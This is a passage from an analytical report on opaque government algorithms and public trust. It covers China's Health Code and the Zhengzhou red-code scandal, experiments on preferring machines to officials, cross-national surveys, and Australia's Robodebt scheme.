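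For *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (2021), the sociologist Chuncheng Liu interviewed 38 users in the spring of 2020. Liu describes a student in Tianjin whose code turned red for no reason he could think of. When the guard at his compound refused to let him in, he climbed the wall. The helpline could only file an appeal and couldn't tell him what was wrong. He waited at home, afraid that the neighbours would see the police or a doctor at the door, until the code turned green again at two in the morning. Nobody explained what had happened. Another interviewee, whose father's code had been wrong, concluded that "the system seems to be quite unreliable now".

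Both reactions are losses of decision trust, and they came about in the same way as Ruth's. Yet most of the people Liu interviewed worried that officials and guards were applying the code too loosely, not that the state was watching them too closely. Some guards waved through people they knew. At one compound in Shanghai, speaking the local dialect was enough to get in without a check.

Elsewhere, officials quarantined people whose codes were green. A journalist from Hubei, the province where the outbreak began, had to stay at home for another two weeks because the local government didn't accept the result. After a retired teacher drove for two days to see his children, residents reported his out-of-town number plate and the local government told him to quarantine. He protested that artificial intelligence and big data had calculated his risk scientifically, and had to ask the city's disease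 control centre to confirm his status. Like the student in Tianjin, he could not explain how the app had reached its result, but he trusted it because the alternative was the judgement of suspicious neighbours.

Liu's interviewees were mostly young. All owned smartphones, and all but one had held green codes in the weeks before the interviews. People who had spent two weeks in quarantine because of an error would probably have been less forgiving. Liu also interviewed them early in the pandemic, before the scandal that best shows what local control of the code made possible.

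### The red codes in Zhengzhou

In April 2022, four banks in rural Henan province told customers that they had suspended withdrawals for system maintenance. When the suspension did not end, depositors began to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. In June, some who travelled there found that their codes had turned red. Chang and Luo (2022), in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*, spoke to people whose codes changed when they scanned in at the city's main railway station.

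An inquiry by the city's discipline commission confirmed their suspicion. South China Morning Post's *China officials who abused health codes* reports the inquiry's finding that 1,317 people received red codes. Of these, 446 had already reached the city, and the codes kept the other 871 from setting out. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, two officials made the decision, one of whom held both a post in the epidemic control centre and a senior position in the local Party body for political and legal affairs. They asked two other officials and a deputy manager at the city's data company to carry it out, so the scheme took only five people.

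University of Cologne's *Rule by Algorithm* (2026) contrasts a law that restricts travel, which people can recognise as political and challenge, with a code that changes colour, which seems to be only data and science. Most people would have found it much easier to recognise the political purpose of a police order banning bank protesters from the city than that of a colour change. *Rule by Algorithm* also summarises an argument that Chinese authorities use algorithms alongside the law in routine matters and to get around the law in politically sensitive ones.

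Depositors probably realized the codes were being misused because so many customers of the same banks got red codes at the same time. Someone who received a single false red code, like the student in Tianjin, would most likely have blamed a technical error. A hidden use of a system is easiest to detect when it affects many people who have something in common and can contact one another, so a careful official who targeted only a few critics might never be caught.

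Anger spread quickly online. Thornton quotes a comment that "unrestricted public power is China's biggest epidemic", and reports that even Hu Xijin, a prominent nationalist commentator, warned that misusing the codes could undermine the legitimacy of the government's Covid measures. One resident filed an administrative petition against the provincial health authority. The commission punished all five people it had identified. But in July, Feng (2022), in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*, found that depositors were again reporting red codes, which an official on the city's hotline confirmed.

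The case shows that exposure can provoke public anger even in a closed autocracy, but not how much trust in the government fell, because no poll compared opinion before and after. By punishing local officials, the authorities also gave people someone other than the national government to blame, so the third link in the chain, from an unfair decision to the body responsible, may have led only to the city government. The fault lay with the people who changed the codes, since the algorithm alone would have kept the depositors' codes green. Someone who followed the scandal could reasonably conclude that the Health Code would be fairer if officials couldn't interfere with it.

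### Preferring a machine to an official

*Power in the Loop*, a study presented at a conference in August 2026, asked Chinese citizens to judge a Health Code decision to quarantine them when they were confident that they posed no risk. In one version, a big-data model made the decision alone. In the other, a human official received the model's assessment and took part in the final decision. People were less likely to call the decision reasonable when an official was involved.

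Neither version was explained, so the result concerns who decides, not the reasons given. It still matters for opacity because governments often respond to complaints about unaccountable software by putting a person in charge of the final decision. That safeguard restored perceived fairness in the German experiment on the EU budget, but it made the decision seem less reasonable in *Power in the Loop*.

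The difference remained after the researchers controlled for people's trust in local and central government, so distrust of government does not fully explain it. Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration, a status that limits access to services in Chinese cities, were especially likely to think the fully automated decision more legitimate. The researchers infer that these groups expected officials to discriminate. Party members were more likely to favour human involvement, which fits the idea that people with connections gain from an official's discretion.

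Other Chinese research also found that people who could expect to do well with a human judge were keener to have one. *Province of Origin, Decision-Making Bias, and Responses to Bureaucratic Versus Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on traffic enforcement with 4,816 people. In some scenarios, residents from other provinces thought an algorithm fairer and more acceptable than an official. *Who Prefers AI to Humans?* (2025), a conference paper, found that people with a college education preferred to have humans evaluate them. It attributes this to human evaluators' tendency to recognise and reward the polish that education gives.

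The mechanism is not limited to autocracies. Miller and Keiser's *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making* (2021) reports an American experiment on whether Black citizens' views of automation depend on the race of the officials who would otherwise do the job. According to Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, the 394 participants, 116 of them Black, read a fictional news story about a town choosing between police officers and a red-light camera for a dangerous junction. The text was the same for everyone, but the photograph showed either two Black or two white officers.

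Among Black participants, 43% preferred the camera when the officers in the picture were Black, and 59% when they were white. The officers' race made no significant difference to white participants. The possibility of a search seems to have mattered, since a camera can issue a fine but can't search a car. Of the Black participants who saw white officers, 36% ranked the possibility of a search among the two most important considerations in judging fairness, compared with 16% of those who saw Black officers.

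Each group had fewer than 60 Black participants, so the real gap could be anywhere from about zero to more than 30 points. The camera is also a poor stand-in for an opaque system, because everyone knows that it photographs cars that cross on red, whereas nobody outside the authorities knew exactly how the Health Code worked. The American result shows that people may prefer a rule they understand to an official they don't trust, and the Chinese result goes further because people there preferred a rule they did not understand.

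People who prefer that AI make a decision may still want a human to be accountable for it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, found that people consider humans more legitimate than AI systems in the role of holding others to account for a decision. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* offers similar evidence, as its Chinese participants cared most about accountability when a decision left them worse off. These findings are compatible with those on the Health Code. A rural migrant may want a model to decide on quarantine, because an official might be prejudiced, and still want an official to answer for the model's mistakes. If a government adds a human to the decision without making anyone answerable for mistakes, it introduces the risk of prejudice without providing the accountability that the migrant wants.

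### Regime type and the chance of finding out

People under very different regimes seem to react in similar ways once they have the facts. As far as an experiment of that size could show, the protest example didn't reduce support for the archive much more in Estonia and Germany than in Russia, as it should have if citizens of democracies were more sensitive to how a state uses its systems. Chinese students also turned against social credit to some extent when they learned what it could punish, and Chinese participants in the replication of the Dutch visa and fraud scenarios valued explanations.

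People in autocracies and democracies differ much more in their chance of learning the facts than in how they respond to them. A reader of Chinese state media could go through 646 reports on social credit and find only one sentence about repression. In the Netherlands, a court publicly struck down the law behind a fraud-detection programme, and the news reached people in Belgium. This supports the view that regime type mainly affects whether people learn about hidden uses of these systems, which would explain why support for them can be high in autocracies even if people there object to repression.

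The evidence for this view is one-sided and easy to overstate, because the experiments give people the information in a plain sentence from a neutral source. This removes the biggest difference between regimes, which is how people get such information. In real life, a Russian who hears that the state archive tracks protesters may hear it from a foreign broadcaster and see state television deny it the same evening. These experiments can't measure whether people would believe the bad news, which is part of how they respond to it.

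People in a democracy may not find out either. The Dutch programme had to reach a court before they did, and Ruth's office could punish rent protesters for years if each of them thought their letter was a mistake. People in autocracies sometimes do find out, as they did in Zhengzhou. Kostka (2023), in *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts*, found a small but significant group of people who doubt such technologies in her combined data from China, Germany, Britain and the United States.

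Whether people expect officials to treat someone like them fairly may predict their preference for a human or a machine better than regime type does. Adding a human to the decision made people view it more favourably in Germany and less favourably in China. But Black Americans leaned towards a machine for much the same reason as rural Chinese residents, and Chinese Party members, like many Germans, wanted a person involved. Autocracies may contain more people who don't expect fair treatment, since courts and newspapers do less to restrain officials there, but every democracy contains some.

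These experiments measure support for systems and the legitimacy of single decisions, and are less informative about trust in the government, which probably both affects and is affected by people's views of these systems. In Russia and elsewhere, people who thought their country was heading in the right direction were more willing to let the state build the archive. Trust therefore helps governments win approval for systems whose uses people cannot see. When a repressive use comes to light, the people with the most goodwill towards the government, who were also the most likely to have approved the system, may be the most ready to blame a few local officials.

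## Surveys comparing countries

Unlike the experiments in Russia, China and elsewhere, which gave people new information and measured their reactions, cross-national surveys record what people already think. The largest covers 47 countries. These surveys ought to show whether opaque government systems reduce trust more in democracies than in autocracies, but most researchers asked whether people accept or trust algorithms, and hardly any asked whether people feel able to find out how a government's systems reach decisions.

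### Accepting algorithms in government

In *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 16,911 people in 16 OECD countries. They surveyed Canadians in May and June 2019 and people in 15 European countries in March and April 2020. Participants read that an algorithm might replace a human in deciding whose tax return to audit, which small business gets a loan or who goes first in a hospital queue. They then marked eight "reasons for governments to use algorithms and AI to make decisions" as acceptable, unacceptable or not sure.

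Overall, 55.6% of respondents accepted at least five of the eight reasons, ranging from 44.3% in France to 67.2% in Italy. Opinion was polarised, since 19% accepted every reason and 19% accepted none. The most popular reason, at 64%, was reducing fraud against the government, which is the purpose of the system that flagged Ruth Haldane's claim. The question didn't mention secrecy, missing reasons or false accusations, so accepting that purpose did not mean endorsing Ruth's letter.

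People answer differently when they imagine an algorithm judging them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in several European countries that asked people to choose between two statements. 16% preferred to have an algorithm judge them, while 64% chose "I feel uneasy if computers make decisions about me."

Differences between countries accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's acceptance, and the rest was among people in the same country. Older, better-educated and better-off people accepted more reasons, and women accepted fewer. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that individual traits like these explain most of the differences between countries.

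Their figures support the narrower conclusion that a person's country is a poor guide to their opinion, but that something about France and Italy themselves, or about how people there understood the question, probably accounts for much of the gap between them. If a typical country's share lies 7 points above or below the average of 55.6%, differences between countries make up only about 2% of the variation in a yes-or-no answer, even with a gap as wide as the one between France and Italy. The traits also have modest effects. Highly educated people accepted, on average, about two-thirds of a reason more than people with little education. If Italy had 20 percentage points more highly educated people than France, its average would rise by only about an eighth of a reason.

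The newest evidence comes from the 2025 wave of the OECD's trust survey. For the first time, the OECD asked people to think about "how government agencies could use AI in the future" and rate, from 0 to 10, their confidence in six outcomes. It counted answers of 6 or more as confident.

| Expected outcome of government AI | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to people's needs | 43% |
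| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

Of the people surveyed, 35% were not confident about any of the six outcomes, and 22% were confident about five or six. On each outcome, up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, so many people probably had no settled view.

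The item about openness comes closer to measuring perceived opacity than anything in the other surveys, but it concerns a government's future conduct in general. Someone could expect a government to publish a list of its AI systems and still expect no explanation of her own score. Another OECD survey, from 2024, covered a situation more like Ruth's. Of its respondents, 40% thought that using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were unsure. Only 32% said they trusted the government with data collected about them through digital tools and AI, and 37% said they did not.

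### Trusting AI is different from trusting a government with it

The largest of these surveys, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people online between November 2024 and January 2025, about a thousand in each of 47 countries. The University of Melbourne ran the study with the accounting firm KPMG. The central question was "How willing are you to trust AI", followed by one of four uses chosen at random: generative AI, healthcare, human resources, or AI in general. None of the four is a use by government.

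Across all countries, 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI. Willingness was highest for healthcare, at 52%, and lowest for human resources, at 42%. Human resources is the closest of the four areas to Ruth's case because it involves AI judging a person's suitability for a job or promotion.

Willingness to trust AI is a poor guide to what people think of AI in government. Norwegians were more willing to trust AI than people in any other rich country. Yet Norway was one of the few places where most people rejected a majority of the reasons for algorithmic government, and in 2025 more than 40% of Norwegians expected none of the OECD's six outcomes.

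Japan shows the opposite pattern. There, 28% of participants were willing to trust AI, compared with 42% in the United Kingdom. But *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) found more support for government AI in Japan. In November 2024 the researchers asked online panels about two "uses of AI in politics", and analysed complete answers from 987 people in the UK and 2,157 in Japan. On a scale from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"), simple routine tasks in public administration scored 3.08 in Japan and 2.72 in the UK. Complex tasks scored 2.75 in Japan and 2.23 in the UK. The researchers did not tell participants what counted as complex, and they acknowledge that people may have had different tasks in mind.

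Answers to abstract questions about the future can also differ from answers about a specific system. In the experiment by Karpa and Rochlitz, Estonians supported a unified state digital archive more than the other four nationalities did. Three years later, Estonia was among the countries where more than 40% of respondents expected none of the OECD's six outcomes.

### Comparing regimes

The United States did not take part in the OECD's survey, but the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports a separate American poll with an identical question, in which 27% said they trusted the federal government. Every country in the OECD's survey is a democracy or a borderline case, so comparing types of regime requires surveys that cover a wider range.

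*Key Factors Affecting European Reactions to AI* (Pham, O'Sullivan and Mai, 2023) compared full and flawed democracies, using a June 2021 survey of 4,006 people in eight European countries. The Economist Intelligence Unit rated France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden as full democracies, and Italy, Poland and Romania as flawed ones. On five-point scales, people in the flawed democracies trusted government bodies more (3.82 against 3.64) and had a more positive attitude to AI (3.85 against 3.54). The paper's summary reports no significant difference in trust in measures to make AI safe, but its results show a small, significant one in the same direction (4.02 against 3.91).

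With 4,006 participants, even small gaps easily reach statistical significance. But in effect the study compares three countries with five, and anything else Italy, Poland and Romania have in common could produce the same gaps. The result agrees with Sidhu and colleagues, who found the highest acceptance in Italy and the lowest in France. People in flawed democracies may expect less of their officials and so welcome AI, as the substitution theory predicts. That theory fits their liking for AI better than their greater trust in government.

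Gillespie and colleagues covered more of the world and found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. China (68%), Egypt (71%) and the United Arab Emirates (65%) were near the top, and Finland (25%) was at the bottom. Most of the autocracies in the survey are emerging economies and most of the rich countries are democracies, so the gap could reflect wealth, political system or both.

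Countries that break this pattern provide mixed evidence on whether regime type matters. In Singapore, a rich electoral autocracy, about half of people were willing to trust AI, more than in most rich countries, which suggests that it does. In Brazil, a democracy with an emerging economy, the figure was 55%, close to the average for emerging economies, which suggests that it doesn't. Half of all participants had a university education, so in poorer countries the survey probably describes the better-educated people who are online.

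Kostka is the best source on regimes because she asked about technologies that states actually use. Her study combines three online surveys, on social credit in China in 2018; on facial recognition in China, Germany, the UK and the US in 2019; and on Covid contact-tracing apps in China, Germany and the US in 2020. The survey company recruited participants through apps and mobile websites and gave them small rewards.

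She uses "strong doubters" for people who somewhat or strongly opposed a technology. They made up roughly 10% or less of people in China, 20% in the US and the UK, and 30% in Germany. Facial recognition had the most strong doubters, with 9% in China, 23% in the UK, 26% in the US and 32% in Germany. Only 2% of Chinese participants strongly doubted social credit or the Health Code.

Doubters were mostly unconvinced that the technologies worked. People who thought social credit useless for making companies obey regulations had about nine times the odds of being strong doubters. In all four countries, people who believed that facial recognition improves security were less likely to be doubters. These findings fit the performance view. Kostka also asked about risks, including surveillance, privacy violations and discrimination, but not whether people could find out how the systems reached decisions.

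*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports an online experiment that varied how much people were told about an algorithm. The 1,921 participants came from 20 countries, including Armenia and Vietnam. They read about algorithms used for trivial purposes, such as recommending restaurants, and serious ones, such as choosing job candidates or supporting court decisions, then answered questions such as "How likely are you to regularly trust this software for decisions regarding hiring?" Some descriptions included a sentence meant to explain the algorithm, for example by saying that it "uses clustering statistical techniques" and predicts well. Overall, adding this sentence made no difference to trust.

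That is weak evidence against explanations, because technical jargon doesn't explain anything to most people. Participants trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high, and those who understood statistics well were especially wary of high-stakes uses. The country comparison is even weaker evidence, because the researchers recruited through social media, the average participant was 26, and there were fewer than a hundred participants per country on average. Trust was lower in Japan, the UK and the US than in Armenia, the baseline country, but only by 0.12 to 0.24 points on a five-point scale.

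The table summarises what each study can say about opacity.

| Study | Fieldwork | Participants | What people judged | Opacity measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kostka | 2018, 2019 and 2020 | Internet users in China, Germany, the UK and the US | Social credit, facial recognition, contact-tracing apps | No |
| Sidhu and colleagues | 2019 and 2020 | 16,911 in 16 countries | Reasons for governments to use algorithms | No |
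| Pham and colleagues | 2021 | 4,006 in 8 countries | AI and government bodies | No |
| *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* | Published in 2025 | 1,921 in 20 countries | Invented algorithms, none run by a welfare office or police force | Varied, using one technical sentence |
| Pickering and colleagues | 2024 | 3,144 in 2 countries | AI doing administrative tasks | No |
| Gillespie and colleagues | 2024 to 2025 | 48,340 in 47 countries | AI in general and three non-government uses | Not in the questions on trust |
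| OECD | 2025 | National samples in 33 countries | Future government use of AI | Partly, as expected openness |

### Which came first, distrust or suspicion?

People who distrust their government tend to be wary of its technology. Kostka found that people with less confidence in the government were more likely to doubt social credit and contact-tracing apps. Pickering and colleagues found that each extra point of trust in government, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 0.13 points more support for AI doing simple tasks in the UK and 0.08 points more in Japan. The OECD found the same tendency among individuals.

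These results would look the same whether suspect algorithms erode trust in government or distrust of the government comes first. In a hypothetical country, half the people trust the government and half don't. No algorithm has reduced anyone's trust, but distrustful people are twice as likely to assume that the government's systems are opaque. A survey there would still find less trust among people who assume the systems are opaque.

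| | Trust the government | Don't trust it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the systems opaque | 150 | 300 | 450 |
| Don't find them opaque | 350 | 200 | 550 |

In this country, a survey would find that only 33% of people who think the systems are opaque trust the government, compared with 64% of everyone else. The gap exists entirely because distrust of the government leads people to see its systems as opaque. Publishing all the code might therefore change people's view of the systems without increasing their trust in the government.

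In their statistical models, Kostka, Pickering and colleagues, and the OECD all use trust in government to predict attitudes to technology, not the reverse. Treating trust as a cause is a modelling choice, and the data can't show whether it is right.

People's general view of AI may also explain part of the association. When Pickering and colleagues controlled for whether people feared AI, thought it beneficial and understood how it could help them, the link between trust and support for using AI in simple tasks fell by about half in the UK, and the link for complex tasks was no longer statistically significant. Trust in government may make people think better of AI, or optimistic people may rate both more highly.

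The OECD used people's opinions on many aspects of government to predict how many of the six AI outcomes they were confident about. The strongest predictor was believing that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately, which was associated with confidence in 0.75 more outcomes. People who thought their country would cut its greenhouse gas emissions were confident about 0.39 more, compared with 0.25 more for people who believed that agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes. Emissions have nothing to do with whether a welfare office explains its scores, but the OECD suggests that regulating technology and cutting emissions both involve managing long-term or fast-moving problems. A simpler explanation is that people who think well of the government expect it to do most things well.

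The pattern among individuals does not hold across countries. The OECD found that high-trust countries are not necessarily more optimistic about government AI than low-trust ones. A country's trust ratings are therefore not a reliable guide to how its people feel about algorithms, and suspicion of algorithms is not good evidence that a government has lost support.

None of this rules out erosion. The British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues found that a description of an uncontrollable AI system lowered trust in government, at least for a few minutes, so both processes may operate together. Ruth might lose trust because of her letter and then read the next one with more suspicion. A single survey would record only her distrust and suspicion, not the order in which they arose.

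### Asking the same people again

A panel study, which interviews the same people more than once, could better separate the two processes. Suppose researchers return to the invented country a year later and look only at the 500 people who trusted the government at first. Of these, 150 had thought its systems opaque and 350 had not. If opacity erodes trust, a larger share of the 150 should now distrust the government, perhaps 45 of them (30%) compared with 35 of the others (10%). If opacity has no effect, about 10% of each group should have changed their minds. Researchers could also test the reverse, whether people who distrusted the government at first were more likely to have become suspicious of its systems.

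In a panel survey, something that happened before the first interview, such as a humiliating visit to a government office, could make people call the systems opaque in that interview and lose trust over the following year. Opacity could then appear to have caused the loss. People who become disillusioned may also stop answering surveys, which would hide some of the loss of trust. The strongest design would start interviewing people before a government introduces a system and continue after some of them have received its decisions and others have not.

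None of the surveys in the table follows the same people over time, but some researchers have repeated their questions with new samples. Repeated surveys show whether a country's average has changed, though not whose opinion changed. They also let researchers compare countries before and after an event. If trust fell by 6 points in a country that introduced a scoring system and by 2 points in similar countries that did not, the system might account for the 4-point difference. This comparison assumes that trust would have changed equally in all the countries without the system, and it works best for events with a clear date, such as the welfare scandals in Australia and the Netherlands.

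The OECD's survey is the most promising series for this purpose. It ran in 2021, 2023 and 2025 with the same core questions, and grew from 22 countries to a wider project covering 42, according to the OECD. Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* (2026) reports that New Zealand's 2025 sample was 2,004 people. A sample of that size can detect national changes of a few points. But the question about government AI first appeared in 2025, so nobody can say yet whether confidence in its openness is rising or falling.

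Answers to two older questions have changed in some countries. Since 2023, the OECD has asked, with slightly different wording, whether the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. The average share of people who expected this stayed about the same, at 42% in 2025, but the share in South Korea rose by 12 points. The share who expect public agencies to use their data only for legitimate purposes was also stable on average, but it rose from 30% to 44% in Japan between 2021 and 2025, and fell by 5 points or more in Colombia, Estonia and Greece after 2023. National opinion can shift this much within a few years, so a single survey can't establish how a country's people feel.

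Gillespie and colleagues repeated some of their questions in 17 countries they had surveyed in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%. Japan had the steepest fall in willingness to rely on AI, from 43% to 21%. People used AI much more at work over the same period, so trust can fall as familiarity grows. The researchers suggest that people learned about the tools' limitations, which would mean that some of the lost trust was unwarranted. These questions are about AI systems in general, so the decline is not evidence that people lost trust in governments.

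### Doubts that people hide

Preference falsification is a further problem for comparisons between regimes. Suppose 40% of people in an autocracy doubt the state's digital systems, but half of them conceal it in surveys. Researchers would report that 20% have doubts. If 30% of people in a democracy have doubts and nobody hides them, researchers would report 30%. The autocracy would look 10 points more trusting than the democracy when it is actually 10 points less trusting.

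Kostka acknowledges that such preference falsification could affect her Chinese results. Strong doubters of facial recognition made up 9% of her Chinese sample and 32% of her German one, so for doubt to be equally common in both countries, about seven in ten Chinese doubters must have hidden it. Guo and Kostka cite studies estimating that respondents exaggerate their support for the Chinese regime, or their trust in the government, by 4% to 28%. If those are percentage points and apply equally to facial recognition, the true Chinese figure would lie between 13% and 37%. Germans would still be far more doubtful at the low end of that range, but the ranking would reverse at the high end.

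People can also hide doubts by giving neutral answers, which let them avoid criticising the state without praising it. Kostka therefore also counts everyone who neither accepted nor opposed a technology as a doubter. For facial recognition, this raises the share of doubters to 34% in China, but also to 63% in Germany, where people had little reason to be evasive. Many neutral answers must be sincere, so we can't tell from this count how many people are hiding doubts.

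Concealment can also distort the link between trust and suspicion. Frightened people are likely to say both that they trust the government and that they do not object to its cameras, while bolder people criticise both. The two answers would then be correlated across the sample even if people's private opinions on the two subjects were unrelated. This makes the link even harder to interpret in an autocracy than in Germany.

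The studies that Guo and Kostka cite used list experiments, which can reduce the problem. Researchers randomly split the sample in half and ask each person only how many statements on a list are true of them. One half sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I have been to the seaside this year". The other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I distrust the computer systems that the government uses to judge people."

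The two halves should agree with the harmless statements equally often, so any difference in the averages must come from the sensitive statement. If the first half averages 2.1 statements and the second 2.5, about 40% of people distrust the systems. If only 20% admit it when asked directly, the other 20% are probably hiding their opinion.

The method depends on people believing that the list protects them. Anyone who agrees with all five statements reveals that they agree with the sensitive one, so researchers choose the harmless statements so that few people would agree with all of them. A frightened participant might also report a lower number just because the list includes the sensitive statement, which would make the estimate too low.

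List experiments are also imprecise, because answers vary for reasons unrelated to the sensitive statement. If individual answers typically differ from the average by one statement, an experiment with 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question. To distinguish 40% in the autocracy from 30% in the democracy, researchers would need more than 3,000 people in each country. The largest surveys in this section have about 1,000 to 2,000 people per country, so a list experiment of that size could detect massive concealment but could not rank countries with similar levels of doubt.

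## Trust after welfare failures in Australia, the Netherlands and elsewhere

The Australian and Dutch welfare scandals both happened while researchers were repeatedly surveying trust. Unlike the participants in the experiments, the people accused lost real money and had years to think about how the state had treated them. Whether the evidence shows a fall in trust depends partly on whom it covers: the people accused, the agency's other clients, or voters who only heard about what happened.

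### An annual income divided by 26

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments that ran from 2015 to 2019. Centrelink, the government service that pays most benefits, compared the earnings people had reported with the tax office's records. Centrelink assesses income every fortnight, because benefits fall as earnings rise, while the tax office mostly needs the total for the year. The scheme therefore divided a person's annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight, a method called income averaging.

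Suppose a claimant named Daniel earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July, when the Australian tax year starts, until December, or A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. He then loses his job, earns nothing until the end of June and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Income averaging spreads his A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. At that income, his benefit should be only A$50, so Centrelink appears to have overpaid him by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, although he owes nothing.

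Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady incomes, and few claimants have a steady income. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government data for the official inquiry and summarised the results on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog. Among claimants with earnings, income was stable over the year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of unemployed people and students, and 5% to 10% of parents. Among those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

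### Notices without workings

*Distress amplification* (2023), a study by the think tank Per Capita of people who received the notices, describes the scheme as a simple system with predefined rules, although its nickname suggests an advanced machine. Anyone who can divide by 26 can understand it. Of Burrell's three sources of opacity, complexity therefore played no part, and lack of expertise played very little. People couldn't understand their debts because Centrelink did not explain how it had calculated them.

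*Beyond the bubble that is Robodebt* (Braithwaite, 2020) describes how recipients were sent notices that did not say the debt was a rough estimate or show the calculation. Before the scheme, officials had looked into discrepancies and sought employers' records themselves. Now recipients had to pay or prove the debt wrong, sometimes with payslips up to seven years old from businesses that had since closed. Heavy demand overwhelmed the phone lines and made the website for submitting documents hard to use. Early in the scheme, Centrelink threatened to add a 10% recovery fee. Many people found it easier to pay than to contest the debt.

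The public found it equally hard to judge the scheme as a whole. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, routinely reduced or overturned the debts but did not publish those rulings. A government appeal would have led to an open hearing, but the government did not appeal.

Robodebt is a good test of the idea that giving reasons raises trust, because the true reason for its debts would have been damaging. If Daniel's notice had said, "We divided your annual income by 26 and assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight," he would have seen the mistake at once. Deanna Amato, who challenged her debt in court, told the inquiry that it was "really obvious" that Centrelink had averaged her income over the whole year, although she had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student payment. Contrary to procedural fairness theory, an honest explanation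 would probably have made people see these notices as less fair, and they would have been right.

Secrecy may therefore have protected trust in the scheme in the short run. A recipient who couldn't remember her earnings from 2011 might have assumed the government's calculation was correct. Once she learned how the scheme worked, she had reason to feel cheated and deceived.

### The inquiry and the bill

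Critics attacked the scheme publicly from late 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, when Amato's test case led it to admit that the debts were unlawful. A later government set up a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that averaging was inaccurate and did not follow the law on calculating income. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

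The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was equally critical of the people who had protected the scheme. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, quotes Holmes on the "dishonesty and collusion" that kept the scheme's lack of a legal basis hidden. She also found that four bodies that might have stopped it, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal, had not hindered it at all.

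One recommendation was to provide a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, plain-language descriptions of how the process works, and access to the algorithms for independent experts. These measures cover nearly everything that earlier sections discussed as transparency. According to Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. It did not agree to a further proposal, at the end of the report, to remove a special exemption for cabinet documents from freedom-of-information law. Secrecy of this kind kept doubts about the scheme's legality out of public view, and a better letter to claimants would not have ended it.

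Estimates of the number of victims differ because some count demands for payment and others count people. Braithwaite cites reports of 470,000 false demands. The New Daily (2023), an Australian news site, reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and that a class action settlement in 2020 was worth A$1.2 billion. Most of this was refunds and cancelled debts, with A$112 million in compensation. Lawyers reopened the settlement after the inquiry uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants. This brings the cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The payments are expected before the end of 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt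 victims to be tax free*, and parliament passed a law in September to exempt them from tax and income tests.

### What recipients and the public felt

Per Capita analysed the written responses of 877 people who received debt notices. Nearly half reported much higher stress, often with anger, and unemployed people reacted more strongly than those with jobs. Per Capita also used software that rates the emotional tone of a text from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and most ratings were between 0.001 and 0.01.

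The study does not measure trust in Centrelink or the government. It also has no comparison group of people who received a correct, fully explained debt, many of whom would also have been upset. The researchers report one result about opacity, that people who received notices later in the scheme were less familiar with how to appeal than earlier recipients. They call this statistically significant, but the p-value was 0.077, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 13, and the usual threshold is one in 20.

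Some writers nevertheless state as fact that trust fell. The Australian Academy of the Humanities quotes the royal commission's finding that Robodebt "undermined trust in government and confidence in the social security system". The commission heard from people who had come to fear Centrelink, so the finding is a reasonable judgement about them. But the commission had no survey showing how many other Australians felt the same.

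Braithwaite goes further and predicts that a government which demands honesty from citizens but lacks integrity itself will lose their cooperation, and that people it has harmed may turn to work in the underground economy. She thinks the tax system is at particular risk. The available trust ratings do not support this part of her argument. In a 2022 report on public services, summarised in HR Career's *Trust rises post-COVID*, the tax office was the most trusted, at 81%, even though it had supplied the data for Robodebt. However, these ratings come from the general public, and they could stay much the same even if a few hundred thousand angry people stopped declaring income.

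In a 2019 poll that Braithwaite cites, most people who had heard of Robodebt wanted the government to shut it down. In June 2020, 74% agreed that the government should apologise and 11% disagreed, according to Essential Report's *Agreement with 'Robodebt' Statements* (2020). These answers show what people thought of the scheme, not how much they trusted the state.

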